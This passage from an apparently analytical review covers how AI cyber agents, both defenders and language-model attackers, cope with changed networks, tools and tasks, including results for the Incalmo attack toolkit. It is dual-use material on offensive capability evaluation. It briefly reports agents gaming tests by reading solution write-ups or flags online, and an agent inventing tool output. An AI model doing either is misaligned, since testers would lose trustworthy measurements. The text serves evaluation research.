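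The bonus protected the critical servers on the two smaller networks but hardly at all on the largest. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the signal became too rare among so many hosts and actions. The adaptive agent protected the servers equally well at every size, and they conclude that the method scales reliably. But with 46 and 61 hosts, it earned a lower reward for the rest of the network than an agent that only monitors. This was the most demanding of the three goals they tried. When the goal was confidentiality, which involves fewer servers, the adaptive agent scored −4,332 with 61 hosts, which was still much better than monitoring alone.

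### New opponents

An agent can also do worse on a familiar network because the attacker behaves differently. Wolk and colleagues altered Meander so that it could attack hosts it already controlled, which wastes turns. An undefended network lost 794 points to this weaker attacker, compared with 972 to the original. Yet five of the six trained agents did worse against it, by 11% to 65%. The altered attacker also retakes hosts it has lost, which the agents had never encountered.

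The two-level model was again the exception. Its score improved from −58 to −42 but was still the worst of the six, so the change in score alone would make the weakest defender look like the most robust.

King and colleagues slowed both standard attackers, BLine and Meander, by having them skip about half their turns. The losses of the agent that had won the second challenge were up to 1,982% greater than before. That agent has a specialist policy for each attacker, and it misidentified the slow Meander as BLine and used the wrong policy. King and colleagues' own agent had a single policy for both attackers. Its losses to the slow BLine fell by half, and it did about as well as before or slightly better against the slow Meander.

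They ran this test with the same fixed-order design that fell to the level of random play when the hosts changed places. An agent that copes with a new opponent can therefore still fail on a new layout, so each needs its own test.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested their agents against versions of BLine that were absent from training and headed for the critical servers. With 61 hosts and confidentiality as the goal, the damage score was 0.88 for ordinary PPO and 0.18 for the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent gave up relatively little reward elsewhere (−1,319 against −1,083 for PPO). Its adaptive rule responds to an attack on a server without having to identify the attacker, so it can't make the winning agent's mistake. However, the rule still has to detect the attack, and it reacts one step late even in the simulator.

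### From simulators to realistic networks

All these agents worked in simulators. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated and real hosts, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn the defence problem into observations, actions, timing and rewards. A graph-based policy may help with part of the modelling gap, but it can't correct unrealistic behaviour by simulated users or attackers.

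More varied training may make agents less dependent on one simulated network. Miles's 2024 poster *AI vs. AI*, from the consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes graph-based agents that trained on up to 80 GPT-4-generated networks, averaging 24 computers each. The agents defended unseen layouts better as the number of training networks increased. The poster also reports the developers' first successful transfer of agents from their simulator to an emulated network with real security software. This approach was over 1,000 times faster than training on a real system. The poster gives no score for the transferred agents, so we don't know how much of their skill they kept.

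The trial most relevant to practical use was part of a research programme run by Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Frazer-Nash and two other companies trained agents in PrimAITE, a simulator of a military communication network. QinetiQ, a defence company that had not helped train the agents, evaluated them and then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment that runs on virtual machines and hardware.

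QinetiQ scored the agents by mission success criteria, which measure how well the network's users can still meet their objectives. The tests covered four mission objectives, for different types of user, and two types of attacker. The evaluators compared normal operation with operation under attack and measured how well an agent helped the network recover. They also ran the agents with no attack to see whether the defence disrupted users' work. An agent that keeps restoring healthy machines might contain every attacker and still fail this test. Mission success is also a better basis for comparing networks than training reward, which often depends on the number of hosts and the length of the game.

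QinetiQ reported in April 2025 that the trial revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust, but it gave no scores. Hicks and colleagues cite a separate report of "some success" in moving an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE after a good deal of engineering work. Neither description shows how far performance fell.

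Unlike nearly all the other results on changed networks, the evaluation was independent of the agents' developers. It wasn't independent of the test environments, though, because QinetiQ's side of the programme supplies both the evaluation and the environments for training and testing, according to the company's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*.

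## Removing, adding and documenting ordinary tools

Some studies have kept the tasks the same and changed the tools, whereas the studies of renumbered and redesigned networks changed the environment. These tool studies all tested language-model agents, and most used CTF tasks or single web applications rather than whole networks.

### Losing the shell or Python

In the joint exercise by national AI institutes, Seah and colleagues tested the effect of removing a tool directly. Two open models, labelled E and F, made ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a hard CTF collection, and each of 79 easier tasks from the InterCode collection. The harness normally gave the models one tool for running shell commands and another for running Python scripts. The researchers removed one or the other but still listed both as available in the prompt.

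Success fell slightly when a tool was removed. Model E's success fell most without the shell tool, while Model F did about equally well whichever tool was missing. Both models found simple workarounds. Without the Python tool, they started Python from the shell, and without the shell tool, they ran shell commands from Python scripts. They also used the harness's text editor more when the shell tool was missing, Model F nearly twice as often as before and Model E seven times as often.

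The workarounds were possible because the testers had only removed two entries from the agent's menu, leaving the shell and Python installed on the machine. The experiment therefore measures dependence on an interface (a particular way of calling a program). An agent that needs Python would pass this test if it found another way to start it. To test dependence on Python itself, the testers would have to uninstall it. Seah and colleagues recommend doing this in future tests, along with blocking shell commands from inside Python.

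The prompt still mentioned the removed tool, which is probably why the agents sometimes called it. Some of the loss may therefore come from the false instructions rather than the tool's absence. Repeating the removal with a corrected prompt would separate the two effects.

The exercise's statistical analysis of all the settings found no significant effect from removing either tool. This may be compatible with Model E's drop, because the analysis estimated one effect of tool access for both models together, so a loss that mainly affected Model E would have looked smaller in the average. The only setting whose effect could differ between the models was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Success rates on Cybench also had little room to fall, since the models succeeded in only about 10% and 8% of attempts in a similar set-up with all their tools. Nearly all the evidence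 about lost success must therefore come from InterCode, where they succeeded in roughly 68% and 57%.

The change in the number of tokens used (the units of text a model reads and writes) was much larger. On InterCode, removing the Python tool raised Model E's total by 604 million tokens and Model F's by 372 million, or about 760,000 and 470,000 per attempt over 790 attempts. Seah and colleagues describe these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases.

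The 120-fold figure is hard to believe. It implies that Model F originally used only about 4,000 tokens per attempt, but another analysis in the same exercise shows its success rate on InterCode still rising steeply at budgets above 100,000 tokens. But even a 13-fold increase is large, and under a tighter budget the same removal could have lowered success much more.

Model E may have adapted less well because it was more prone to getting stuck. Even with all its tools, it made exactly the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F.

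### Adding a hundred tools

Kali Linux is an operating system that comes with a large collection of security-testing programs. Ubuntu is a general-purpose system without that collection. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench and compared a Kali environment containing more than 100 security tools with Ubuntu. Kali raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, which would be 19 more tasks out of 200.

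The comparison is between two operating systems, so it shows the value of the whole tool collection rather than of any one tool. A few programs might account for most of the gain. Merves and colleagues also varied the prompts and found that automatically written prompts and tips for each category of task often lowered scores on Kali. A tester who compared prompts only on Ubuntu might therefore choose one that lowers scores on Kali.

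Memorized solutions could also contribute to the gain. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which used the same collection, the tasks come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and published solutions to old CTF tasks often name the program used. An agent that remembers such a solution can follow it directly only if that program is installed. Repeating the comparison on new tasks would show whether Kali helps as much when the agent has no solution to remember.

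The choice of model seems to matter much more than the tools. Merves and colleagues extended an earlier system, D-CIPHER, which solved 19% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). Their version solved 59% with Claude Opus 4.5. If the Kali environment accounts for about 10 points of that 40-point difference, the newer model is the most likely explanation for most of the remaining 30 or so.

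#### CyberStrike with 30 tools and with 115

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether an agent that already has a decent toolkit gains from a bigger one. The paper compared 13 open-source attack systems on 22 web challenges, with two attempts at each. One system, CyberStrike, ran with 30 tools and with 115, using DeepSeek-V3.2 both times.

The smaller version scored 55 and the larger one 58. These are weighted scores, not percentages. They fit a scheme of 2 points for a success on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, which gives the following numbers of successful attempts:

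| Challenges | 30 tools | 115 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Medium (9) | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Hard (4) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| All (22) | 23 of 44 | 24 of 44 |

The larger version had one more success in 44 attempts than the smaller one. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to chance and conclude that the number of tools has limited influence. However, if the attempts are treated as independent, the 2-percentage-point difference in success rates has a standard error of about 11 points. These results would easily fit a gain as large as the one from Kali, or an equally large loss.

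The toolkits changed how the agent worked. With 115 tools, specialised security programs made up 20% of its calls on easy challenges, 34% on medium ones and 41% on hard ones. With 30 tools, their share was between 7% and 8% on both easy and medium challenges. The agent with 30 tools wrote more code instead, and Python's share of its calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones. The institutes saw the same kind of substitution.

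The smaller version solved none of the hard challenges, and the larger version succeeded in only one of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues argue from the smaller version's failures that writing code can't replace specialised tools on hard challenges, but nearly all of these challenges were too hard for both versions.

They also warn that a large toolkit can lead an agent to overlook the tool it needs. On one medium challenge, the larger version spent most of its turns on general-purpose tools, never called a program designed for the type of weakness involved, and failed. The smaller version solved it, so a large toolkit wasn't necessary. But this is a single case, and the agent may have failed for a reason unrelated to the tool it ignored. A better test would add irrelevant tools to a toolkit that works, without removing any, and count how often the agent still picks the right one.

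In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents ten tasks that involved finding flaws in the source code of real programs. Each agent then repeated the tasks with CodeGraph, a tool for looking up which parts of a program refer to which. Success fell from eight tasks to seven for one agent, from five to four for another and from five to two for a third. The fourth agent solved all ten tasks both times, but its costs rose by about 30%. No agent solved more tasks with the extra tool, though the falls may be due to chance because each agent tried each task only once with the tool and once without it.

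### From no tools to any tool

Iordache's (2026) thesis, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, covers a wider range of conditions. Iordache gave three models 15 cryptography tasks under three conditions, with three attempts per task. In the first condition, the models had no tools and could only read the files and reason. In the second, they could also run Python with its built-in functions. In the third, they could also install any Python package or command-line program from the internet.

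| Model | Reasoning only | Plain Python | Any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning version | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| Average | 5.2% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

Plain Python added 38 points, and access to everything else took away 4. The gain from Python is unsurprising, because these tasks need exact calculations with large numbers, which language models do badly without running code. Iordache also chose tasks on which tools were likely to help, which makes a gain less surprising.

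The average for the third condition combines very different results across tasks. On one task, success rose from 11% with plain Python to 89% when the models could use any tool, because they could install a package that already had the necessary function. Across all attempts, the three models together solved nine of the 15 tasks at least once with plain Python and ten with unrestricted access. So the extra tools made one or two difficult tasks solvable but lowered success on others.

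Iordache suggests that weaker models lose track of the task when they have to choose and install tools. Haiku's results fit this explanation, but its drop from 18 successes in 45 attempts with plain Python to 11 with unrestricted access is only about one and a half standard errors. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, because Haiku reached the 300-second limit less often with unrestricted access (44% of attempts, down from 60%). More than a quarter of its attempts with unrestricted access ended early without a solution, which never happened with plain Python.

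The conditions differed in their instructions as well as their tools. Each had its own system prompt, and the first condition also included a reminder at every step that the model should use only its own reasoning. The differences in instructions probably explain little of the 38-point gain, but they could explain some of the much smaller gap between the other two conditions.

### Having a tool and knowing how to use it

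In *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model chooses the right tool and whether it gets the details of the command right. They gave models 5,000 requests in ordinary English and asked for the exact command to carry out each one. The requests covered 1,642 programs available on Kali Linux.

The test has three levels of help. At the first, the model sees only the request. At the second, it also gets the names of 20 programs, including the right one. At the third, it gets the official documentation for all 20 as well. These are the average results for 24 configurations of open-weight models:

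| Information given | Right program | Whole command exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| Request and 20 names | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| Request, names and documentation | 94.6% | 73.1% |

The list of names nearly eliminated mistakes in choosing a program, but most commands were still wrong. The documentation made no difference to the choice of program, but it corrected most of the details in the commands. The most common errors were in options, the settings that tell a program how to run, which the models misspelled or invented. A test that gives an agent an unfamiliar program without documentation is therefore likely to measure how well the agent remembers options more than how well it can do the job.

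Documentation helped DeepSeek-V3.2 more than it helped GLM-5.2, a newer model. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 33.0% of the commands correctly from the request alone and 84.5% with documentation. GLM-5.2 did better from the request alone, at 41.3%, but reached only 74.8% with documentation.

Closed models have even more built-in knowledge of the commands. Given only the request, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 61.7% of the commands correctly and Claude Opus 5 wrote 44.0%. Opus left more than a quarter of the requests unanswered, apparently because of its safety restrictions. On the requests it answered, it scored 59.9%, almost the same as Sol.

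These scores don't directly measure success on a network. KaliBench compares each command with a reference answer and doesn't run it, so it can mark a working command as wrong because it differs from the reference. The model also gets only one attempt, whereas a real agent would see the error message, open the program's help page and try again, so the scores without documentation understate what an agent can do. Scores at the third level, which provides documentation, may be too high, because a language model wrote the requests from that same documentation and real requests may match it less closely.

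#### Documentation for a working agent

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added missing tool documentation and usage instructions to a complete agent, the earlier attack system PentestGPT. Its completion rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

The experiment was meant to confirm a classification of failures. Two researchers had read 200 failed runs from five systems and sorted them into two groups. In 42% of the runs, the agent had a correct plan but lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but managed the work badly, for example by forgetting passwords it had found or committing to one line of attack too early. Deng and colleagues argue that better tools can fix only the first group.

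They attribute 68% of failures on the web challenges to tooling. If that held for PentestGPT and better tooling fixed all of those failures, its completion rate would have risen from 27% to about 77%, but documentation raised it only to 38%. Either the agent also needed other improvements to its tools, or many of the failures that looked like tool problems had a second cause that appeared only once the agent had the right instructions.

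Deng and colleagues also tested the systems on GOAD, a Windows network of five machines on which an attack takes five to ten steps. The balance was different there, with 79% of failures in the second group. Documentation and better tools would probably help less on a network than on a short web challenge, because the agent has more chances to lose track of what it has found.

The value of documentation also depends on the model. PentestGPT scored 27% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 and no added documentation, it scored 42%, more than it did with GPT-4o and the added documentation. The gap between the best and worst of the five systems also shrank, from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that many harness features make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

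Worked examples can also teach an agent to use its tools. EnIGMA, an agent from the same period, added tools that keep a session open, such as a debugger, and put solved examples in the prompt. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that the new tools raised EnIGMA's solve rate by 2.1 points and the examples raised it by 6.2. The full system solved only 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, so both gains were measured when agents were far weaker.

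#### How the agent calls the tool

A typed interface leaves an agent fewer details to remember. It presents a tool as a form with named fields, and the harness checks the entries before the program runs. If the agent leaves out a required value or puts text where a number should be, it gets an error immediately. Without a typed interface, the agent has to write the whole command itself, as in KaliBench.

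Deng and colleagues built typed interfaces for 38 security tools into a new version of PentestGPT. With Claude Opus 4.5, it completed up to 91% of the web challenges, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. But the new version also included a planning method and a separate memory, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the interfaces alone. When the researchers removed the components one at a time, the tool layer mattered most on short tasks, while planning and memory mattered more on long ones.

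In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, three harnesses ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same main analysis programs installed. OpenCode, which rejects malformed tool calls, solved all ten tasks for a total of $8.58. The harness published with Cybench, which extracts the command from the model's text, solved five for $49.34, and EnIGMA's harness solved five for $21.06.

Installing a program is clearly not enough to ensure that an agent benefits from it. However, OpenCode's better result may not come from its checks on tool calls. The other two harnesses also differ from OpenCode in cutting off older parts of the record, which Lu and colleagues say may discard useful information and make the agent repeat its analysis. Turning off only the checks in OpenCode would show how much they contribute.

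A more structured interface can also make an agent worse. Peng and colleagues ran Claude Code with a Kali terminal and a simple prompt, and it scored 69, higher than most of the specialised systems. Tinyctfer, a specialised system also built on Claude Code, scored lower. It required the model to check each suspected weakness through a separate Python tool. On one challenge, the plain version could send a test input from the terminal and immediately read the reply, while Tinyctfer had to write a script each time. Its script recorded a failed test only as "blocked" and left out the website's message listing the characters it refused. The plain version saw that message and could change its next attempt to avoid those characters.

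Models also differ in which interface suits them. In one of the systems, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 tended to write Python scripts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly sent single terminal commands. If testers removed only the Python tool, GPT-5.2 would have to change its approach more than DeepSeek-V3.2, and the measured difference in tool dependence would partly reflect the testers' choice of tool. They should therefore remove each main tool in turn, as the institutes did.

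### Familiar tools and renamed ones

An agent that uses a scanner well, with documentation and a good interface, may be good at learning tools, or it may have seen thousands of examples of that scanner in its training text. The two kinds of agent would do equally well until they had to use a scanner they had never seen.

Testers could measure how much an agent relies on familiarity with a scanner by comparing its success with the original and with a copy that does the same job under a new name. They would also have to rename the options and reword the help page and output, because a model can recognise a well-known program from any of these. Everything else would have to be equal, including the clarity of the documentation, and the agent would need enough steps to read it. Without documentation, the result would be much less informative, because nobody can guess the options of an unknown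 program.

None of the experiments on security tools described so far did this. The nearest equivalent is Gu and colleagues' study outside security, in which renaming the actions hardly affected most untrained models but hurt models trained on recorded runs. Security tools could give a different result because their options are numerous and often irregular, so a model benefits more from having memorized them.

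KaliBench offers some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues trained a small security model, RedSage, on 3,504 further examples, first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning. The share of commands it wrote exactly right from the request alone rose from 19.7% to 32.2%. When it also had documentation, the share rose only from 67.2% to 69.4%. The training seems to have improved the model's recall of the programs much more than its ability to follow instructions.

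The training examples covered 962 of the 1,642 programs in the test, and the other 680 appeared only in the test. The main results combine the two groups. Comparing the groups would show whether the model had learned the details of particular programs or how to write commands more generally, although it might have seen even the 680 in its original training text.

Renaming would also be easy to try on KaliBench. The test never runs the commands, so nobody would have to build new programs. Researchers would only need to change the names of the programs and options consistently in the documentation and the reference answers, then repeat the level of the test that provides documentation. A model that reads the documentation should score about the same as before, while one that relies on memory would keep writing the old options, and the scoring would show exactly where.

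This would test single commands, but familiarity can affect an agent in other ways over a whole task. EnIGMA sometimes made up a tool's output without calling the tool, and then treated it as real. A model can do this convincingly only if it knows what the tool's output looks like. Renaming tools and changing their output format might therefore make made-up output rarer, or at least easier to spot.

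Newly written tools would be a stricter test than renamed ones because they can't resemble anything in the training text. But a new tool may also be easier to use than the one it replaces. Toolkits designed for agents, such as Incalmo, are new to the model and also simplify its work, so an agent's success with one doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar tool that is as hard to use as the ordinary ones.

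## Giving agents a purpose-built attack toolkit

Incalmo goes much further than better documentation or a typed interface because it handles most of the technical work of an attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed it after finding that language models could solve CTF tasks but not attack a whole network. The model only decides what to do next, such as taking over a certain server, and Incalmo generates and runs the commands.

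### What the toolkit does

The model can choose among five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining higher privileges on a host, searching a host for information, and copying data out. These closely resemble the five actions in NetSecGame, but here they run on virtual machines with real services. The model writes a short program that calls the tasks, so it can, for example, scan every known network in one loop.

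A separate program, called a task agent, carries out each task. In the standard version, task agents contain no language model. When the model issues a command to move to a server, the task agent looks for a known attack that fits the server's weaknesses and runs it.

Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the attack has revealed about the network, so the model can look up a host instead of searching through old command output. Another service uses the database to suggest routes to a target, and a third maintains a stable connection to each host the agent controls.

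### The networks and their scores

The developers tested Incalmo on MHBench, a collection of networks they built for attacks involving many hosts. They designed the first ten by hand, with 25 to 50 hosts each. One imitates the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Two of its web servers face the internet, and the personal data is in 48 databases behind them. Another imitates the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and the others use layouts such as a chain or a star. The developers later added 30 networks with layouts generated by a program.

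Each network has a number of critical assets, which are either files to copy out or hosts to control completely. An agent gets five trials of up to 75 minutes, and the developers calculate three scores:

- Success: whether the agent obtained at least one asset in at least one trial.
- Reliability: the number of trials in which it obtained at least one asset.
- Total acquisition: the share of all assets that it obtained in at least one trial.

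The success score is generous because an agent needs to obtain an asset in only one of five trials. If it has a probability p of doing so in each trial, it succeeds on the network with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. An agent that obtains an asset in 20% of trials therefore has a 67% chance of counting as successful, and at 40% the chance is 92%. Total acquisition also pools the trials, so an agent can score 100% without taking all the assets in any one trial.

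### Results with and without the toolkit

In June 2025, Anthropic reported results for six models on the ten networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, no model completed an attack on any of the ten. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest, copying a single file out of one of the chain networks.

Those totals combine the six models, so they don't show how well each one did. In a later test of ten models, each model with Incalmo obtained at least one asset on six to nine of the networks. The toolkit also mattered more than model size. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine networks between them, while large models succeeded on two with ExpertPromptShell, the best of the earlier systems. In ExpertPromptShell, the model writes shell commands.

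The developers then ran Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks. It succeeded on 37 with Incalmo and on three with ExpertPromptShell, so its tool dependence was 85 percentage points. With Incalmo, it obtained at least one asset in every trial on 28 networks and collected all the assets on nine. With ExpertPromptShell, it never collected more than 24% of the assets on any network.

This is a fair test of tool dependence in one respect, because the goal was still reachable without the toolkit. Incalmo's task agents ultimately run ordinary commands and programs, which a skilled person with a shell could also write. But removing Incalmo takes away the five tasks, the attack library, the database and the stable connections all at once, so the 85 points measure their combined value.

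The networks had no active defences and contained only known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also acknowledged that the developers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, and that attacking real networks would require new ones.

### How the agents failed without it

To find out why the earlier systems failed, the developers compared the agents' logs with reference solutions. They describe four problems:

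- **Irrelevant tasks.** Depending on the model and network, between 47% and 90% of ExpertPromptShell's commands did nothing to advance the attack. Agents attacked services that had no weakness, and one system often tried to cover its tracks on its own machine.
- **Faulty execution.** When ExpertPromptShell attempted a relevant task, it used incorrect commands 6% to 41% of the time.
- **Fragile control.** After breaking into a host, the agent often repeated the break-in for every later command instead of setting up a lasting connection. This became less reliable with each further host in the chain.
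- **Overloaded memory.** One run of 108 shell commands filled the model's context with 54,000 tokens. A single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

The figures for irrelevant tasks probably overstate how badly the agents planned. The developers counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it, and an agent on an unfamiliar network can't know in advance which tasks those are. If one service in ten is vulnerable, an agent that sensibly checks all ten will spend most of its effort on services that turn out not to matter.

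Some of the failures clearly came from bad decisions, though. PentestGPT ran at most six commands before giving up. In one run, it found a web server and correctly concluded that it should look for weaknesses, but didn't work out how.

### Was planning missing, or execution?

The developers also changed parts of Incalmo to see which ones the models needed:

| Version of Incalmo | Models | Networks | Result |
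|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 10 | Each model succeeds on 6 to 9 |
| Model can't query the database or suggested routes | Several | 10 | Success on 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| 19 small actions replace the five tasks | 10 | 10 | No success |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out all five tasks itself | 1 | 3 | No success |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out only the moves between hosts | 1 | 3 | Success on all 3 |

Most surprisingly, no model obtained anything on any network in the version with 19 small actions. These ready-made actions ranged from reading a file to running a particular attack, and the models could still query the database and the suggested routes. If incorrect commands had been the only problem, the actions should have solved it.

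The developers conclude that the larger tasks are important. That seems right, but the limited set of actions may also have contributed to the failure. The models in this version could use only the 19 predefined actions, while a shell would have let them do anything the list left out. They did worse than ExpertPromptShell, which had an ordinary shell and no special toolkit and succeeded on two of the ten networks. Adding a shell to the 19 actions would show whether the list was too restrictive.

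The versions in which Sonnet 3.5 took over from the task agents tested execution most directly. The model could move between hosts when ordinary programs did the rest, but it failed when it had to do everything. The developers also saw promise in how it scanned, tried to gain privileges and copied data, but they don't list searching a host for information among its strengths.

Small weaknesses in execution matter more in a long attack. For example, if each step works 90% of the time and any failure ends the attack, a five-step attack succeeds 59% of the time and a 20-step attack only 12%. Real agents can retry, so the decline would be less steep, but Sonnet 3.5 had at most ten interactions for each task, which may explain some of its failures.

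Planning problems also remained when Incalmo handled the execution. The three networks on which Sonnet 4 failed required one scan from outside and another from a host inside, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results. In other trials, the model stopped after obtaining one asset, although it could have queried the toolkit for further routes. Claude Haiku 3.5 once wasted 35 minutes by taking over the same 15 web servers twice.

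The models therefore lacked some of both. They could plan well enough to build an attack from five large, reliable tasks, but not from many small ones. The list of tasks probably helped with planning too, because it follows the usual stages of an attack, from scanning the network to copying data out.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a shell

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it tested several of its models on nine of these networks without Incalmo, giving them a shell on a Kali Linux machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, at least one model obtained an asset on four of the networks, and no model obtained any on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 consistently did better than Sonnet 4 and succeeded on the dumbbell layout, where every earlier model had failed.

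In 2026, Anthropic published a closer comparison on the Equifax network. With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 explored its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. In two of five trials, Sonnet 4.5 used only the shell to identify a well-known flaw in a web server, write a working attack from memory and continue to the databases.

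Together with the developers' tests, this gives the following results for the Equifax network:

| Model | Shell only | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Never found the targets | All 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One file | All 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success in 2 of 5 trials | No published result |

Two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. It's also unclear how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes a post in which Anthropic says the model can take all the personal information in the simulation, but Anthropic's comparison lists two or more database files. The lower figure may describe only the run that Anthropic chose as an example. Either amount counts as a success, because taking one asset is enough.

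Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. The shell run is weak evidence about its technical knowledge, because the model gave up before it needed any. The developers' tests even suggest that it had some of this knowledge, because it succeeded on the Equifax network when it had to carry out the moves between hosts itself, including breaking into a web server. It may have used standard attack software to do so, but it evidently had more technical ability than it showed in the shell run.

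### Dependence on a toolkit can fade

Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 couldn't attack the Equifax network, but Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could. The network and toolkit hadn't changed, so tool dependence varies with the model as well as the toolkit, and a result for one model may not hold for the next. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 without added tool documentation outperformed GPT-4o with it.

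Sonnet 4.5 came out only seven months after Sonnet 3.7, the weakest model in Anthropic's charts. Anthropic expects specialised harnesses to become less necessary as models improve.

But nobody can calculate Sonnet 4.5's tool dependence from these results, because Anthropic doesn't report a run with the toolkit. Anthropic writes that the model can't make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks without the toolkit. That suggests it would make progress with the toolkit, which is likely given how well older models did. There appear to be no published results both with and without Incalmo for any model newer than Sonnet 4.

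Newer models have since compromised harder networks in AISI's tests, so Sonnet 4.5's failures on the five networks are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. A current model might gain almost nothing from Incalmo, or even do worse with it if the five tasks kept it from using a better method of its own.

### Knowledge from the toolkit, knowledge from training

Incalmo's results on the 30 generated networks, each with its own layout, look like good evidence of transfer, though much of the success is due to the toolkit. Sonnet 4 failed on only three of the 40 networks overall, so it must have succeeded on at least 27 of those 30. The toolkit keeps track of addresses and routes, so the model can request every host on a network without knowing how the administrators numbered them. The wrapper around Ondřej and colleagues' concept-based agent did a similar job.

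More importantly, the toolkit already contained attacks for the weaknesses in the networks. A success shows that the model could choose sensible targets when a working attack was available, but not that it could have found a way in if the toolkit had contained nothing suitable, as might happen on a network the developers had never seen.

Testers could check this by deleting one necessary attack from the library and giving the model a shell as well. A model with the relevant skill would write the missing attack itself and use the toolkit for everything else. Testers could also replace the weakness with a new one, so that the model couldn't rely on recalling a published attack.

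That second change matters for Sonnet 4.5 too, because its knowledge came from training instead of a toolkit. It immediately recognised a flaw that had been public since 2017 and reproduced an existing attack. This skill is useful to a real attacker because organisations often leave known flaws unpatched, as Equifax did. It should work on any network with the same flaw, whatever the layout, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on networks whose flaws are obscure or new.

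Sonnet 4.5's success on the dumbbell layout is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the web servers there run a vulnerable version of the same software as those in the Equifax network. The model may have used one remembered attack on both. Testers could see how much of its success depended on that memory by keeping the two layouts but giving each a different, less familiar flaw.

The model may also have known something about the networks. The Equifax breach is well documented, and the developers expected MHBench to end up in training data after its release. They argue that earlier models probably hadn't seen such networks, since those models failed on them. But a model can fail on a task it has read about, and the argument doesn't apply to a model that succeeds.

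## Rewriting tasks the agent can already solve

Most CTF tests reuse puzzles from past competitions, and players often post write-ups afterward. A model that saw a write-up in training may solve the puzzle partly from memory. This is called training contamination, and outsiders can rarely measure it because they can't see the training text.

An agent can also find a solution while the test is running. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, calls this solution contamination and notes that it can happen even when a task is newer than the model. In 2025, the centre searched its own Cybench logs and found that GPT-5 had solved tasks using online write-ups or flags three times, and o3 once. Agents had also found one solution in a configuration file that the testers had accidentally left accessible. Milner and colleagues describe a more recent case in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target,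 so it read the flag in the competition organisers' write-up in their public code repository.

Testers can prevent most lookups by cutting off the internet and clearing leftover files out of the test machine. They can't delete what a model remembers, so they have to change the task, for example by rewriting it so that it looks different but has the same solution. An agent should still solve the rewritten task if it understands the puzzle, but fail if it only recognises the original text.

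### Twenty-four versions of each puzzle

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool called Evolve-CTF that rewrites puzzles written in the programming language Python. Its simplest change is to rename things. These invented lines check whether the digits of a code add up to 42:

```python
def check_code(digits):
    total = sum(digits)
    return total == 42
```

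After renaming, they might look like this:

```python
def velora(pagina):
    kettle = sum(pagina)
    return kettle == 42
```

Both versions accept exactly the same codes, so a solution to one is a solution to the other.

The tool can also insert redundant loops, conditions, functions or comments, or a mixture of all four that adds about as much code as a single kind does. For example, it can add a loop that runs only while a list has fewer than zero entries. The loop never runs, but a reader has to notice that. A separate program called PyObfuscator can make the file unreadable by replacing every name, encrypting the text strings and compressing the result. An agent then has to unpack the file before it can study the code.

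Honarvar and colleagues made 24 versions of each puzzle, including the original, by combining six choices of insertion (none, one of the four kinds, or the mixture) with original or new names, and with or without PyObfuscator. They used each puzzle's reference solution to confirm that the rewritten versions were still solvable.

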